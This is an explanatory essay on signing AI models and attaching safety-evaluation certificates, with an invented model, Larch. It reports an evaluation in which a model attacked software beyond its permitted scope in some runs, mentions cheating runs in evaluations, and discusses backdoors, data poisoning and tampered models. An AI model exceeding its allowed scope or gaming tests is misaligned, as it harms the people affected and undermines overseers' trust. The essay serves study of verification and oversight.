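# Cryptographic certificates for AI models after external safety evaluation

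## Whether a certificate issued before release can replace later checks

A model certificate is a signed statement that an AI model, identified by its exact files, obtained a given result in a given evaluation. An outside evaluator tests the model before release, records the result alongside a digital fingerprint of the files, and signs the statement with a key that only the evaluator holds. Anyone who later obtains the files can confirm that the statement refers to them and that nobody has edited the statement since it was signed. The technique comes from software publishers, who have signed their programs for decades, and Google (2025) has released a library for signing AI models.

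If a certificate issued before release could show that a model is safe, the companies that deploy it might be able to drop daily checks, such as filters on its answers or repeated audits, and save a good deal of money and trouble. But showing that a model is safe takes more than a valid signature. Following one model from training to use shows what else is needed.

### An invented model

Larch is an imaginary language model with eight billion parameters. Its developer plans an open-weight release, so anyone will be able to download the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. At two bytes each, the weights fill about sixteen gigabytes. The developer wants Larch to pass the safety evaluation and knows more about the model than anyone else ever will, including which earlier versions misbehaved and which public tests the team practised on.

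The developer sends Larch's files to an outside evaluator, who gives the model 2,000 dangerous requests, such as asking for help making a chemical weapon, and counts 1,970 refusals. The evaluator knows the questions, the scores and which files it loaded, but has only the developer's account of how Larch was made. The evaluator signs a certificate that includes the score, and the developer publishes it with the weights.

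A hosting company downloads Larch and its certificate, then sells access to the model over the internet. The host can check that its copy matches the certificate, but it has to trust the evaluator about the score and what it means. Only the host knows the configuration, which is everything that shapes the deployed model's behaviour: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede each conversation), the filters, the tools and the serving software. Most of this can differ from what the evaluator tested.

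The last party is the user, such as a pharmacy chain that builds a customer assistant on the host's service. The pharmacy can read the certificate, but it only exchanges text with the model and never handles the model's files, so it has to trust the developer, the evaluator and the host. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how a malicious provider could abuse this trust by deploying a different model from the one an auditor correctly certified, without users being able to tell.

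A nurse who runs Larch on her own laptop has the model's files, but they probably won't match Larch's certificate, even if everyone involved has acted honestly. People who run models locally typically use a quantized copy, in which someone, usually a third party, has rounded the weights to fewer bits so that they fit into ordinary memory. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies and found none that recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file, bit for bit, from its source. The finding reflects poor record-keeping rather than sabotage. When they supplied two settings that the publishers of four repositories had left out, they reproduced seven of eight files.

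### What the cryptography does

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The commonly used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same digest, so in practice a digest identifies one exact sequence of bytes. It carries no information about what those bytes do when a computer runs them. Computing a digest is quick. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, a tool that checks a model file against its recorded digest before loading it, measured 3.3 seconds for a one-gibibyte file. At that rate, Larch would take a little under a minute on the same machine.

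The evaluator has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The reader still needs an independent way to know whose key it is. A valid signature also doesn't show that the signed statement is true.

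NVIDIA already signs each version of every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue. The signature covers a list of the digests of all the files, so customers can check where the files came from. A model certificate adds a test result. Larch's would record that the model with the listed digests refused 1,970 of 2,000 requests in a specified version of the test, under specified settings, on a specified date.

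Developers who keep their weights secret can instead use a commitment, a published value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the secret and ρ is a random number. The scheme must be hiding, so that com reveals nothing about m, and binding, so that the developer cannot later open the same com to a different m. In their example, an insurance company's claims model passes an audit, and the company publishes a commitment to the model at that time. The company can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the statement being proved is true, to show each customer that the committed model decided their claim.

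A transparency log is a public record to which issuers add signed statements, and outsiders can detect if any are later deleted or altered. Suppose the evaluator gave two customers certificates for the same digest and the same test, one reporting 1,970 refusals and the other 1,600. If customers accept only certificates that appear in the log, both would have to be there, and anyone could compare them, although the log would not show which is true.

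### Two kinds of runtime check

People use "runtime check" to mean two different things. An identity check establishes whether the system in use is the one the evaluator certified. A behaviour check examines what the system receives, produces or does, whether or not it is the certified one.

*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) describes a gate that checks the identity of small program modules before admitting them to a larger workflow. The gate first verifies the signature on the module's certificate, then computes the module's SHA-256 digest and compares it with the one in the certificate. It rejects the module if either check fails. The nurse could do the same with a file on her laptop, but the pharmacy would need some form of remote proof because the file sits on the host's machines.

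The gate in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) is an example of a behaviour check. An AI agent works on a set of files through nine tools, including commands that delete files, move them and change their permissions. Before each action runs, the gate tests it against formally stated rules, regardless of which model proposed it. To evaluate the gate, the designers insert 18 actions already known to be unsafe into the agent's runs and check whether the gate stops them.

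Identity checks and output filters miss different problems. If the certified Larch model, with every bit unchanged, tells a pharmacy customer to take ten times the proper dose, it still passes every identity check, but a filter on doses could catch the error. That filter would not detect the host secretly replacing Larch with a cheaper model that gave correct doses.

### The case for stopping at the certificate

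The best argument for replacement starts from the fact that an evaluation happens once, while a runtime check adds computation to every request. *ServeGuard* (2026) proves a constraint on an adapter, a small trained add-on to a model. For the small language model GPT-2, the proof takes 555 seconds to make and 4.1 seconds to verify, after which the model runs as fast as before. By contrast, a full cryptographic proof that the right model produced an answer takes hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

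Hardware can do the job for less. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran a model of Larch's size inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), against $2.61 on an ordinary processor without the isolation and $0.12 on a graphics processor. These costs make the case for replacing later checks look somewhat stronger than it is, because the prototype could not use graphics processors. Its designers expect an overhead of perhaps five times once it can. Ordinary text filters should cost far less still.

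A certificate can also be used where a monitor cannot reach. The nurse may work without a connection, and the certificate can be stored on the same disk as the weights. But offline use can be difficult. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), a study of practitioners who use the signing service Sigstore, participants complained that its transparency log was hard to use on disconnected networks. A laptop that never goes online will also not receive notice that the evaluator has withdrawn a certificate.

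Privacy is another reason to prefer a certificate to monitoring by outsiders. Outside monitors would read the questions that customers ask the pharmacy's assistant about their illnesses, while a certificate doesn't require anyone to read them. Privacy is only a weak objection to a filter that the pharmacy runs on its own computers, and it is no objection to an identity check on the files.

Supporters can also cite signed software as a precedent. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose extending Sigstore from open-source software to open models. Google goes further and writes that signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. In context, though, this means trust that nobody tampered with the model between the developer and the user. Signed software is also a weaker precedent than it looks,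 because operating systems kept confining programs and scanning them for malware after they began checking signatures.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) is a much better precedent, and it uses no signatures. It describes a way for the kernel, the core of an operating system, to run untrusted code safely at full speed. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, which includes a procedure that works backwards through a program, instruction by instruction, to build a logical formula. An instruction that reads memory adds the condition that the address is readable, and one that writes adds the condition that it is writable. If the formula holds, no run of the program can touch forbidden memory. The programmer attaches a proof of the formula, and the kernel checks the proof once, then runs the code with no further checks. For a set of small programs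 that sort network traffic, the check took between one and three milliseconds. If an attacker alters the code, either the proof becomes invalid or the altered code still obeys the policy.

Here a certificate replaces runtime checking because the policy states the property exactly and the proof covers every possible run. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the kernel meets a precondition on every call, such as passing the program a valid address. Larch's certificate, by contrast, reports a count from 2,000 runs, and nobody has a formula for "refuses dangerous requests".

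### Five premises

For Larch's certificate to do what the kernel's proof does, all of the following would have to be true.

1. The certificate names one exact artifact and shows who issued it. A certificate for "Larch", with no digest, would cover whatever anyone chose to call by that name.
2. The evaluator ran the evaluation on that artifact and reported it correctly. This could go wrong without any lie about the score, if the evaluator tested Larch over the developer's servers and copied the digest out of an email.
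3. Passing the tests shows that the model has the property in use. It might not, if the developer had trained Larch on the test questions.
4. What users reach is what the evaluator tested. The nurse's quantized copy breaks this premise, and so might a new system prompt at the host.
5. The property, once shown, needs no watching and does not lapse. Suppose that six months after release somebody publishes a trick that gets round Larch's refusals. Not a byte has changed, and the pharmacy still has a problem.

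The premises are separate, and evidence for one does not support the others. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, similarly divide a safety claim into two assertions: that some configuration was evaluated and showed the property, and that the system other people now use is that configuration. Either assertion can be false while the other is true.

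### Three positions

Someone who accepts all five premises can hold that the certificate suffices, but no one appears to have defended this position in print for general-purpose models. The closest proposal is in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which envisages a worldwide standard for hardware that runs only code that can prove it complies with a specification. However, the proofs would cover ordinary code rather than neural networks. AI systems would write this code, or other tools would convert the networks into it. *ServeGuard* lists the behaviour of the served model as "not certified".

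A more popular view is that a certificate needs identity checks beside it, so that users can verify the fourth premise instead of assuming it. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a TEE receives the evaluator's test and the developer's model in encrypted form, runs the test, and publishes the result to a transparency log. Later, the user's prompt goes to a TEE that aborts unless the digest of the loaded model matches the log. The user receives the answer with signed evidence linking it to the model, the model's score and the prompt. The pharmacy would then have to trust the hardware maker, but would no longer have to take the host's word for which model answered.

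Ristea and Mavroudis reason similarly that if the deployed system is the one the auditor certified, "the certification stands", and if not, the auditor must certify again. They set aside whether the certified claim was true in the first place, so their argument should not be read as opposing monitoring. Luck and colleagues do address that question. They argue that a single audit can support conclusions about later use if the test data are independent of the model and its training data, but only for requests drawn from the same distribution as the test. The third premise therefore requires an evaluator who takes care to keep the test data independent, and the fifth requires that requests after release continue to resemble those in the test.

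Those who doubt that either will hold want behaviour checks as well. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* promotes signing as "a digital certificate of authenticity" but also says that failures of AI systems are often subtle and require continuous monitoring. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* keeps a gate in front of every action even though its certificates are formal proofs. These checks remove much of the certificate's appeal, because they again add overhead to each request and the pharmacy has to decide who may read its customers' questions.

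## How a model is signed and its origin recorded

The first premise is that Larch's certificate names one exact artifact and shows who issued it. A released model is a folder of files, so the parties first need a way to refer to the whole folder. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, provides this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents OMS as a standard for models of any type and size that covers weights, settings files and even datasets with a single signature.

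### From a folder to a signed bundle

Suppose Larch's folder holds seven files: four weight files of about four gigabytes each, a file of settings such as the number of layers, a tokenizer (the table used to split text into word fragments) and a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. The signing tool computes the digest of each file and lists it beside the file's path. This list is the manifest, M = {(path₁, d₁), …, (path₇, d₇)}, where dᵢ = H(fileᵢ) and H is the hash function.

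The tool then turns the manifest into a statement in the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed claims about software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which lists artifacts and their digests; a predicate, which contains the claim about them; and a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim. In a plain OMS signature, the subject lists the files and their digests, and the predicate is little used so far. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the tool that implements OMS, mentions a plan to include model cards in the predicate. Model cards are documents in which developers describe a model.

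The developer signs the statement with a private key. The tool puts the statement and signature into an envelope, then wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds what a reader needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, the bundle is a single file that can be stored beside the model, so attaching it doesn't require changing the weights.

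Simpler methods would also detect tampering, but they work poorly for models. If the developer signed each of Larch's files separately, someone could combine the new weights with an older chat template, and every signature would still verify. If the developer packed all sixteen gigabytes into one object and signed that, correcting the settings file would mean redistributing the whole object. With a manifest, the developer can make the same correction by issuing a new signature and one small file.

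The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, suggests in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that a signer can also compute a root digest for the manifest, so that other documents can refer to the entire model by one value. Larch's evaluator could use this value in the certificate, but would also have to record how it was computed, because the signing tool supports more than one hash function, can hash files whole or in pieces, and can skip chosen files. Sigstore instructs users in *model_signing.hashing* to apply the same settings when they sign and when they verify. Otherwise, two people with identical copies of Larch could get different digests.

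The example in Sigstore's documentation leaves the README file out of the signature. The README doesn't affect how the model runs, but developers often include test scores in it. If Larch's developer had left it out, anyone who redistributed the model could change 1,970 refusals to 2,000 in the README without invalidating the signature. The evaluator's certificate is therefore a more reliable source for the score.

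### What verification reports

To verify Larch, the nurse gives the tool the model's folder, the signature file and the identity or key of the signer she expects. The tool checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digest of every file, and compares the new list with the signed one. Unlike signing, verification can't run on default settings, because the nurse has to specify which signer she trusts.

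| What happened to Larch | Manifest's signature is valid | Files match the manifest | Signer is the expected one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| One byte of the weights changed | Yes | No | Yes | Rejected |
| Someone added a file | Yes | No | Yes | Rejected |
| An impostor altered the weights and signed the new files | Yes | Yes | No | Rejected |
| The developer trained in a hidden fault, then signed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

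In a demonstration, Red Hat signs a two-billion-parameter IBM model, deletes the settings file and verifies the model again. The tool reports "Signature mismatch". The message doesn't show why the files differ, and a failed download would cause a mismatch just as an attack would. IBM therefore tells users of its signed Granite models to check that they have downloaded all the weight files before verifying.

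The signature on the impostor's version of Larch is mathematically valid, and the manifest matches the altered files. If the nurse copied the expected signer's identity from the impostor's download page, the tool would accept the model. She needs to get that identity from somewhere the impostor doesn't control. The evaluator could help by naming the developer's signing identity in the certificate.

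Checking the signer can catch changes that tests miss. In *AICert v1.0*, Millet describes how his company, Mithril Security, edited the open model GPT-J-6B to spread misinformation and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Standard benchmarks did not detect the change. A signature check would have detected it if the original developer had signed the model and users had required that developer's signature.

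The timing of the check also matters, because some file formats, including Python's pickle, can run code as they load, and a check after loading is too late to stop it. CoSAI recommends verifying a model straight after download and, ideally, again immediately before loading it from disk. The second check would catch a change that someone made while Larch was stored on the host's servers.

### Whose key it is

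A developer can sign a model without managing a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default. The developer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate tied to that login. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in its transparency log, and proof of that entry lets people verify the model long after the certificate expires.

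Automated systems can sign in the same way, with the address of a particular workflow, for instance on GitHub, as the identity instead of a person's email address. For Larch, the nurse would then know which automated process signed the model, but not who could edit that process.

Developers who prefer to manage their own keys can generate a key pair and publish the public key. They can keep the private key in a hardware device that does the signing. A public key alone doesn't identify its owner, so users need another source to confirm that it belongs to Larch's developer.

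An organisation can also run its own certificate authority to vouch for the keys its departments use, so that users need only one root certificate to check all its models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download a model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then run the tool to check the signature. All three downloads come from NVIDIA's own catalogue service. An attacker who controlled that service might be able to replace them with a matching set, though a customer who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

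The log is the main advantage of the login method. With the other two, the bundle contains only a key or a chain of certificates, and the developer may never learn that someone else has used its key. Sigstore gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model in the company's name. The insider's signature can't be verified without a log entry, which the company can see. The company will notice the entry only if someone checks the log, so Sigstore advises signers to monitor it for their own identity. In October 2025, Sigstore was still developing a tool to automate this.

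### Stolen keys and shared secrets

Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign any file, and users cannot distinguish the result from the developer's own work. Short-lived certificates leave a thief much less to steal, but a thief who takes over the developer's GitHub account could request a new certificate and sign a doctored copy of Larch. This would at least leave a public trace, unlike signing with a stolen bare key. Users also need another way to learn that a key has been stolen and should no longer be trusted, because the signature itself doesn't show this.

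Some tools use a shared secret instead of a public and private key pair. Modelstamp, the file checker by Dhekne, offers a message authentication code, t = HMAC(K, M), where M is the manifest and K is a secret shared by the producer and the verifier. The verifier recomputes t, and a match shows that somebody who knew K approved the manifest.

A code made with a shared secret key, K, cannot prove who published a file, because anyone who can check the code can also make one. If Larch's evaluator used this method, the host would need K to check the certificate. The host could then use K to write itself another certificate with a perfect score, and an outsider could not tell which of them had written it. A model certificate that outsiders can rely on therefore needs a public-key signature.

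Dhekne tested Modelstamp in eight scenarios. It rejected a changed model, an edited digest, an unsigned replacement for a signed model, and a replacement that used an untrusted key. It accepted four others:

- a new model with a new manifest, when neither carried a code
- an unsigned manifest in which someone had edited the description of the model
- a replacement by someone who held the shared secret
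- an old model and manifest that had once been valid.

All eight results matched the design's stated limits, and Dhekne warns against reading them as a detection rate. Public-key signatures stop verifiers from forging files, but on their own they don't stop anyone from reusing an old signed file. If the developer fixed a flaw in Larch and signed the new version, a host could keep serving the old version, and its signature would still be valid.

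### Records of where a model came from

A signature on a list of files does not show how the developer made them. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, and a provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim attributes some quality to the model, such as a benchmark score. Larch's certificate is a property claim.

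All three depend on the person who makes them. CoSAI advises deciding whether to trust the signer before checking the signature, and trusting the signer less if a claim turns out to be false. This works reasonably well for companies that deal with each other for years, but it helps the pharmacy less if the first false claim harms a customer.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) say that a language model's provenance record should identify the datasets and how the developer sampled from them, the training scripts, the versions of supporting software, the main training settings, the type of processor, and the start and end times. The developer would record these details as in-toto statements and sign them through Sigstore. Each statement would include the digest of the finished model, so that nobody could attach a carefully trained model's record to a different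 model.

Software developers already have a framework, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), for recording how a program was built. Sigstore has a separate project to generate SLSA records for models, using GitHub's automation service or Google's cloud.

Records can also link a model to models derived from it. For example, a supplier might fine-tune Larch (train it further) on medicine leaflets and sell the result to the pharmacy as Larch-Rx. The supplier would verify Larch's signature before training, then sign a record for Larch-Rx that includes Larch's digest among the inputs. The pharmacy could follow the digests from Larch-Rx back to Larch, and from there to the datasets that Larch's developer listed.

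If researchers later discover that one of those datasets was poisoned, they can use the same links to find every recorded model that descends from it. The links don't carry Larch's test score over to Larch-Rx, because the two models have different weights. The links also stop wherever somebody failed to keep records. Liu and Tsai found poor record-keeping among publishers of quantized models, which suggests that this will happen often.

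### Records signed by hardware

In the schemes so far, the developer's own software writes the provenance record and the developer's key signs it. A dishonest developer could list a clean dataset, train on a different one, and still produce a record that passes verification.

AICert, the tool Millet describes, is meant to make this harder. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that can establish which software a computer has loaded. The developer specifies a fine-tuning job in a settings file. The TPM checks that nobody has tampered with the system, and AICert ties the digests of the training code and data to the digest of the resulting weights. The TPM then signs the record with its key. Anyone who has the training inputs can hash them and compare the results with the digests in the record.

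To falsify an AICert record, the developer would have to defeat the TPM, not just type in the name of another dataset. That is a real improvement, but AICert uses virtual TPMs, which are software that a cloud company typically runs for the customer, so readers have to trust that company too. AICert is also a proof of concept that covers only fine-tuning. Its record for Larch-Rx could show that the supplier started from Larch, but not how the original developer trained Larch.

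A digest alone doesn't prove that a developer did not train a model on copyrighted or biased data, although Millet writes that AICert enables developers to prove this. Somebody still has to read the data, and a record of fine-tuning leaves out everything the base model learned earlier. The record would also be accurate if the developer had forged the data before training.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single chain from the training data to each answer the model gives. The developer signs a record of the data, then a record of the weights that includes the digest of the data record. Further records cover any quantized copy and each deployment, and a key tied to the deployment signs the answers. An auditor could work backwards from any answer, checking a signature and a digest at every step.

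The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. It has a single author and no endorsement from the IETF, so it is better read as a detailed idea than as an emerging standard. It was due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless a new version replaced it.

Sharif uses a Merkle tree for the training data. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the digests together in pairs, repeating until only one value remains. The developer can later prove that a given document was in the collection without revealing the others. The tree cannot prove that a document was absent, so a publisher could not use it to confirm that its books were left out.

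Sharif's sample record covers 15 million documents and lists all of them as licensed and none as flagged by a screening for poisoned data. Signing these values wouldn't make them correct. Sharif also cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents, or one in 60,000 for a collection of this size, were enough to compromise a model. If the screening missed them, the record would include their digests with the rest.

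A long chain also concentrates risk in one key. In Sharif's design, a root key that lasts for years certifies model keys that last for months, and these certify keys that sign answers for days or weeks. Sharif acknowledges that a thief with the root key could forge the whole chain, and proposes keeping it in secure hardware and requiring several people to be present whenever it is used.

### What the guidance asks for, and who follows it

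CoSAI asks developers to sign every model they produce, including fine-tuned and quantized versions. They should sign as soon as training ends and preferably again at publication, because an insider could alter the weights in between. Users should check the signer against a written policy and then check the files. The policy can include other rules, such as a ban on pickle files. Sites that distribute models should verify signatures on upload, but CoSAI thinks users should repeat the check.

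Few organisations will do all this at once, so CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. An organisation first signs its models without describing what is in them, then adds links to the models and data they came from, and finally adds detailed records that software can check against policy. A host that automatically refused any model without a passing safety score would be at the highest level.

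The guidance sometimes overstates what signing achieves. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but also claims that it makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. If anything, a valid signature on a harmful model would make it easier to prove where the model came from.

Most documented adoption comes from a few large companies. NVIDIA began signing its NGC models in March 2025 and claims to be the first major distributor to do so. It signs them just before publication, so the signatures protect models on their way to customers but not in the earlier period after training, when CoSAI sees a risk from insiders. IBM signs its Granite models with the same tool, but calls the feature experimental and says changes to it may break existing uses.

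Public sharing sites were further behind when the tool reached version 1.0 in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle showed whether an uploaded model was the one its developer meant to release. Sigstore built the tool so that these sites could add it to their upload process. Sigstore has also introduced a component that validates signed models in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. This component might suit Larch's host. Google called version 1.0 stable, but six months later the package's listing still classed it as alpha software.

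### A valid signature on malicious code

In 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update that carried the company's valid signature but contained a hidden way in for attackers. According to most public accounts, the attackers altered the program while SolarWinds was building it, and the company's normal process then signed the result. CoSAI instead cites the case as an example of a leaked signing key.

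If that account is right, short-lived certificates would not have helped, because nobody needed to steal a key. CoSAI argues that attackers who want to stay hidden must compromise both the system that makes a model and the system that signs it, but this is true only if the two are properly separate. The Sigstore project hopes that training software will eventually sign a model automatically whenever a developer saves it. This would be convenient and would lead many more developers to sign their work, but an attacker inside the training system would get a signature just as easily.

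When the nurse verifies Larch, she learns that her files are, byte for byte, the ones the holder of a particular key or login signed. She does not learn whether Larch is safe, whether its developer trained it honestly, or whether the files contain malicious code. Dhekne points out that a model that was already malicious when someone recorded its digest will pass every later check. Tan and colleagues add that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a rare trigger.

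Supporters of signing can reply that finding malicious content is a job for scanners and evaluators, and that signing makes their findings more useful. If a malware report on Larch contains the digest and the scanner's signature, anyone can tell whether the report applies to their files and who is responsible if it is wrong.

Tan and colleagues base their proposal on this idea, describing a gate that examines a model before an organisation trains it further or uses it. In their example, a team downloads a model that has no identified signer and comes in a format that can run code on loading. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model, and records what is missing and how to fix it. If the organisation then loads the model in an isolated environment and sees it try to contact outside computers, the gate blocks the model. They have not yet reported any results, so it is unclear how many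 harmless models such a gate would delay.

Larch's host could require the developer's signature, a malware scan and the evaluator's certificate, and refuse the model unless all three referred to the same root digest. The certificate would then have to cover the same files that the host was about to load. This satisfies the first premise, as long as the certificate records how the evaluator computed the digest and the host knows from an independent source which keys to trust. If someone later found a backdoor in Larch, the evaluator could not claim to have certified some other version, and every host could check whether it was running the affected files.

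## How to prove that an evaluation was run on a particular model

The second premise is that the evaluator ran the evaluation on the artifact named in the certificate and reported the results correctly. This can be false even if nobody lies, because developers often want outside tests before they have finished a model, so the evaluator may test a version that the public never uses.

### Tested versions and released versions

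In April 2025, Meta entered a model from its Llama 4 family in LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The entry was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one it released for download. Anyone who chose the released model because of its LMArena rank was relying on a different model's score. If the ranking had included a digest of the entry's weights, people could have hashed the files they downloaded and seen that the digests didn't match.

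A developer makes many snapshots, or fixed versions, of a model under one product name. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, evaluated an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. In May, it added the result to the chart in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with the word "early" after the model's name. This is more open than Meta's practice, but readers can't tell from that word how far the snapshot differed from the model customers later used.

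In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the model a security exercise in a simulated environment and counted how often the model attacked software outside its scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity.

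In its account of an incident during another cyber test, AISI explained that it deliberately disables developers' filters to find out what a model can do without them, and that the public does not get models in this form. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate of the danger has good reason to test this way. The mismatch between the tested and public versions probably made Astra look more dangerous than the service OpenAI sells, whereas Meta's mismatch made its model look better than the one people could download. A certificate that named only the product would mislead readers in both cases.

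OpenAI's results for Astra conflict with AISI's. The model's system card reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both organisations could be right, because they used different tasks and perhaps different snapshots and safeguards. But someone who has only the name "GPT-6 Astra" on each result can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks and how much from the model.

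A digest of the weights would identify only part of the system that was evaluated. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes several layers of protection, including refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers, and efforts to detect and disrupt abuse afterwards. Only the trained refusals are in the weights. The system AISI tested and the public service could therefore have the same weights but behave very differently, so the certificate also needs to record the rest of the configuration, including which filters were on.

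The problem came up again in December 2026, when AISI published test results for two versions of Astra on a simulated company network that it had built to be hard to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both versions, with their safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested the newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release, and that customers got it with stricter safeguards.

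AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router had given the models an easier start than intended. Even perfect proof of which model took the test would not have revealed this, so the second premise needs evidence about the test as well as the model.

### Relying on the evaluator's signature

The simplest evidence is the evaluator's signed statement. Signing adds almost no work to the test, but readers have to trust that Larch's evaluator loaded the files it hashed and counted the refusals honestly.

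Because Larch is an open-weight model, a second evaluator with the same questions could download the released files and repeat the test. It might not get exactly 1,970 refusals, but it would notice if the true figure were nearer 1,600. The first evaluator could also remove most doubt about whether it tested the released version by repeating the test on the files after the developer publishes them.

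Neither is possible if the developer keeps the weights secret. METR writes that, for non-public models, it has to set up access controls and deal with the quirks of a new API, an interface through which it sends text to the model and receives answers. An evaluator that works only through an API has no files to hash, so any digest it puts in the certificate has to come from the developer. It can honestly sign that something on the developer's servers achieved a score, but it doesn't know whether that was the model with this digest.

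The evaluator can avoid the problem by asking for the weights, but a developer may fear a leak. Running the test on the developer's premises protects the weights but exposes the questions, which the developer could then use in training. TEEs and zero-knowledge proofs offer ways to resolve this conflict.

| Evidence | Whom readers must trust | What can stay secret | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's signature | The evaluator | The questions, and the weights if the evaluator guards them | Almost nothing beyond the test |
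| Test inside a TEE | The hardware maker, and whoever approved the test code | The weights and the questions | Many times the usual price on ordinary processors, less on graphics processors |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whoever chose the test, and the designers of the proof software | The weights and, with extra work, the answers and questions | Very high for large models |

The signature's advantage over the other two methods is that it can cover human judgement. METR first chooses software to give the model tools and manage its work, and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs each task in a larger set six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and often has to restart some because the equipment or the tasks need fixing. Human reviewers look at runs that may involve cheating and change the scores where necessary. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A TEE could prove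 that a program produced a given score, but not that a reviewer was right to change it.

### Remote attestation

A TEE protects a model and a test from the owner of the machine they run on. But the developer and the evaluator may be far from that machine, and they receive only messages from it. Remote attestation assures them that the messages come from a real TEE running the right program, rather than from an ordinary computer imitating one.

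When the TEE starts, a secure chip hashes each piece of software as it loads, beginning with the firmware. The chip records the results in special registers, usually by the rule r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(component)), where ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. Software that loads later can add to the register but can't set it back to an earlier value, so a malicious program can't hide that it loaded.

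The chip then signs the register values with a key that is supposed to never leave the chip. Schnabl and colleagues write the resulting attestation as A = ({d, …}, PCR, σ), where PCR stands for the register values, σ is the signature, and d is any extra data that the program inside the TEE sent to the chip for inclusion.

The evaluator checks σ with the hardware maker's public key, then compares the PCR values with the expected ones, which it can compute by building the program from its published source code. If everything matches, a genuine chip loaded exactly that program. This doesn't show that the program is free of bugs, which someone has to check by reading the source.

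The extra data make private communication possible. The program creates a new pair of keys inside the TEE and puts the public key in d. The evaluator then knows that this key belongs to the program it has just checked, and can use the key to encrypt its questions so that only that program can read them. The developer can do the same with its weights.

### Attestable Audits, step by step

The design by Schnabl and colleagues is for cases where the developer won't share its weights, the auditor will show its test only to a regulator, and the machines belong to someone neither side trusts. It has separate protocols for preparing the model, auditing it and answering users.

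The first step is optional. The developer encrypts the full model, M, and sends it to a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE decrypts the model and quantizes it to make a smaller version, M_q. It hashes both versions, signs the two digests together and publishes this attestation in a transparency log. It then returns M_q to the developer in encrypted form and shuts down. Outsiders can confirm that a published procedure produced M_q from M, without seeing either model.

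This step would fill the gap that Liu and Tsai found in the records of quantized copies. If Larch's developer quantized the model in this way, the nurse could hash the copy on her laptop and look up the hash in the log.

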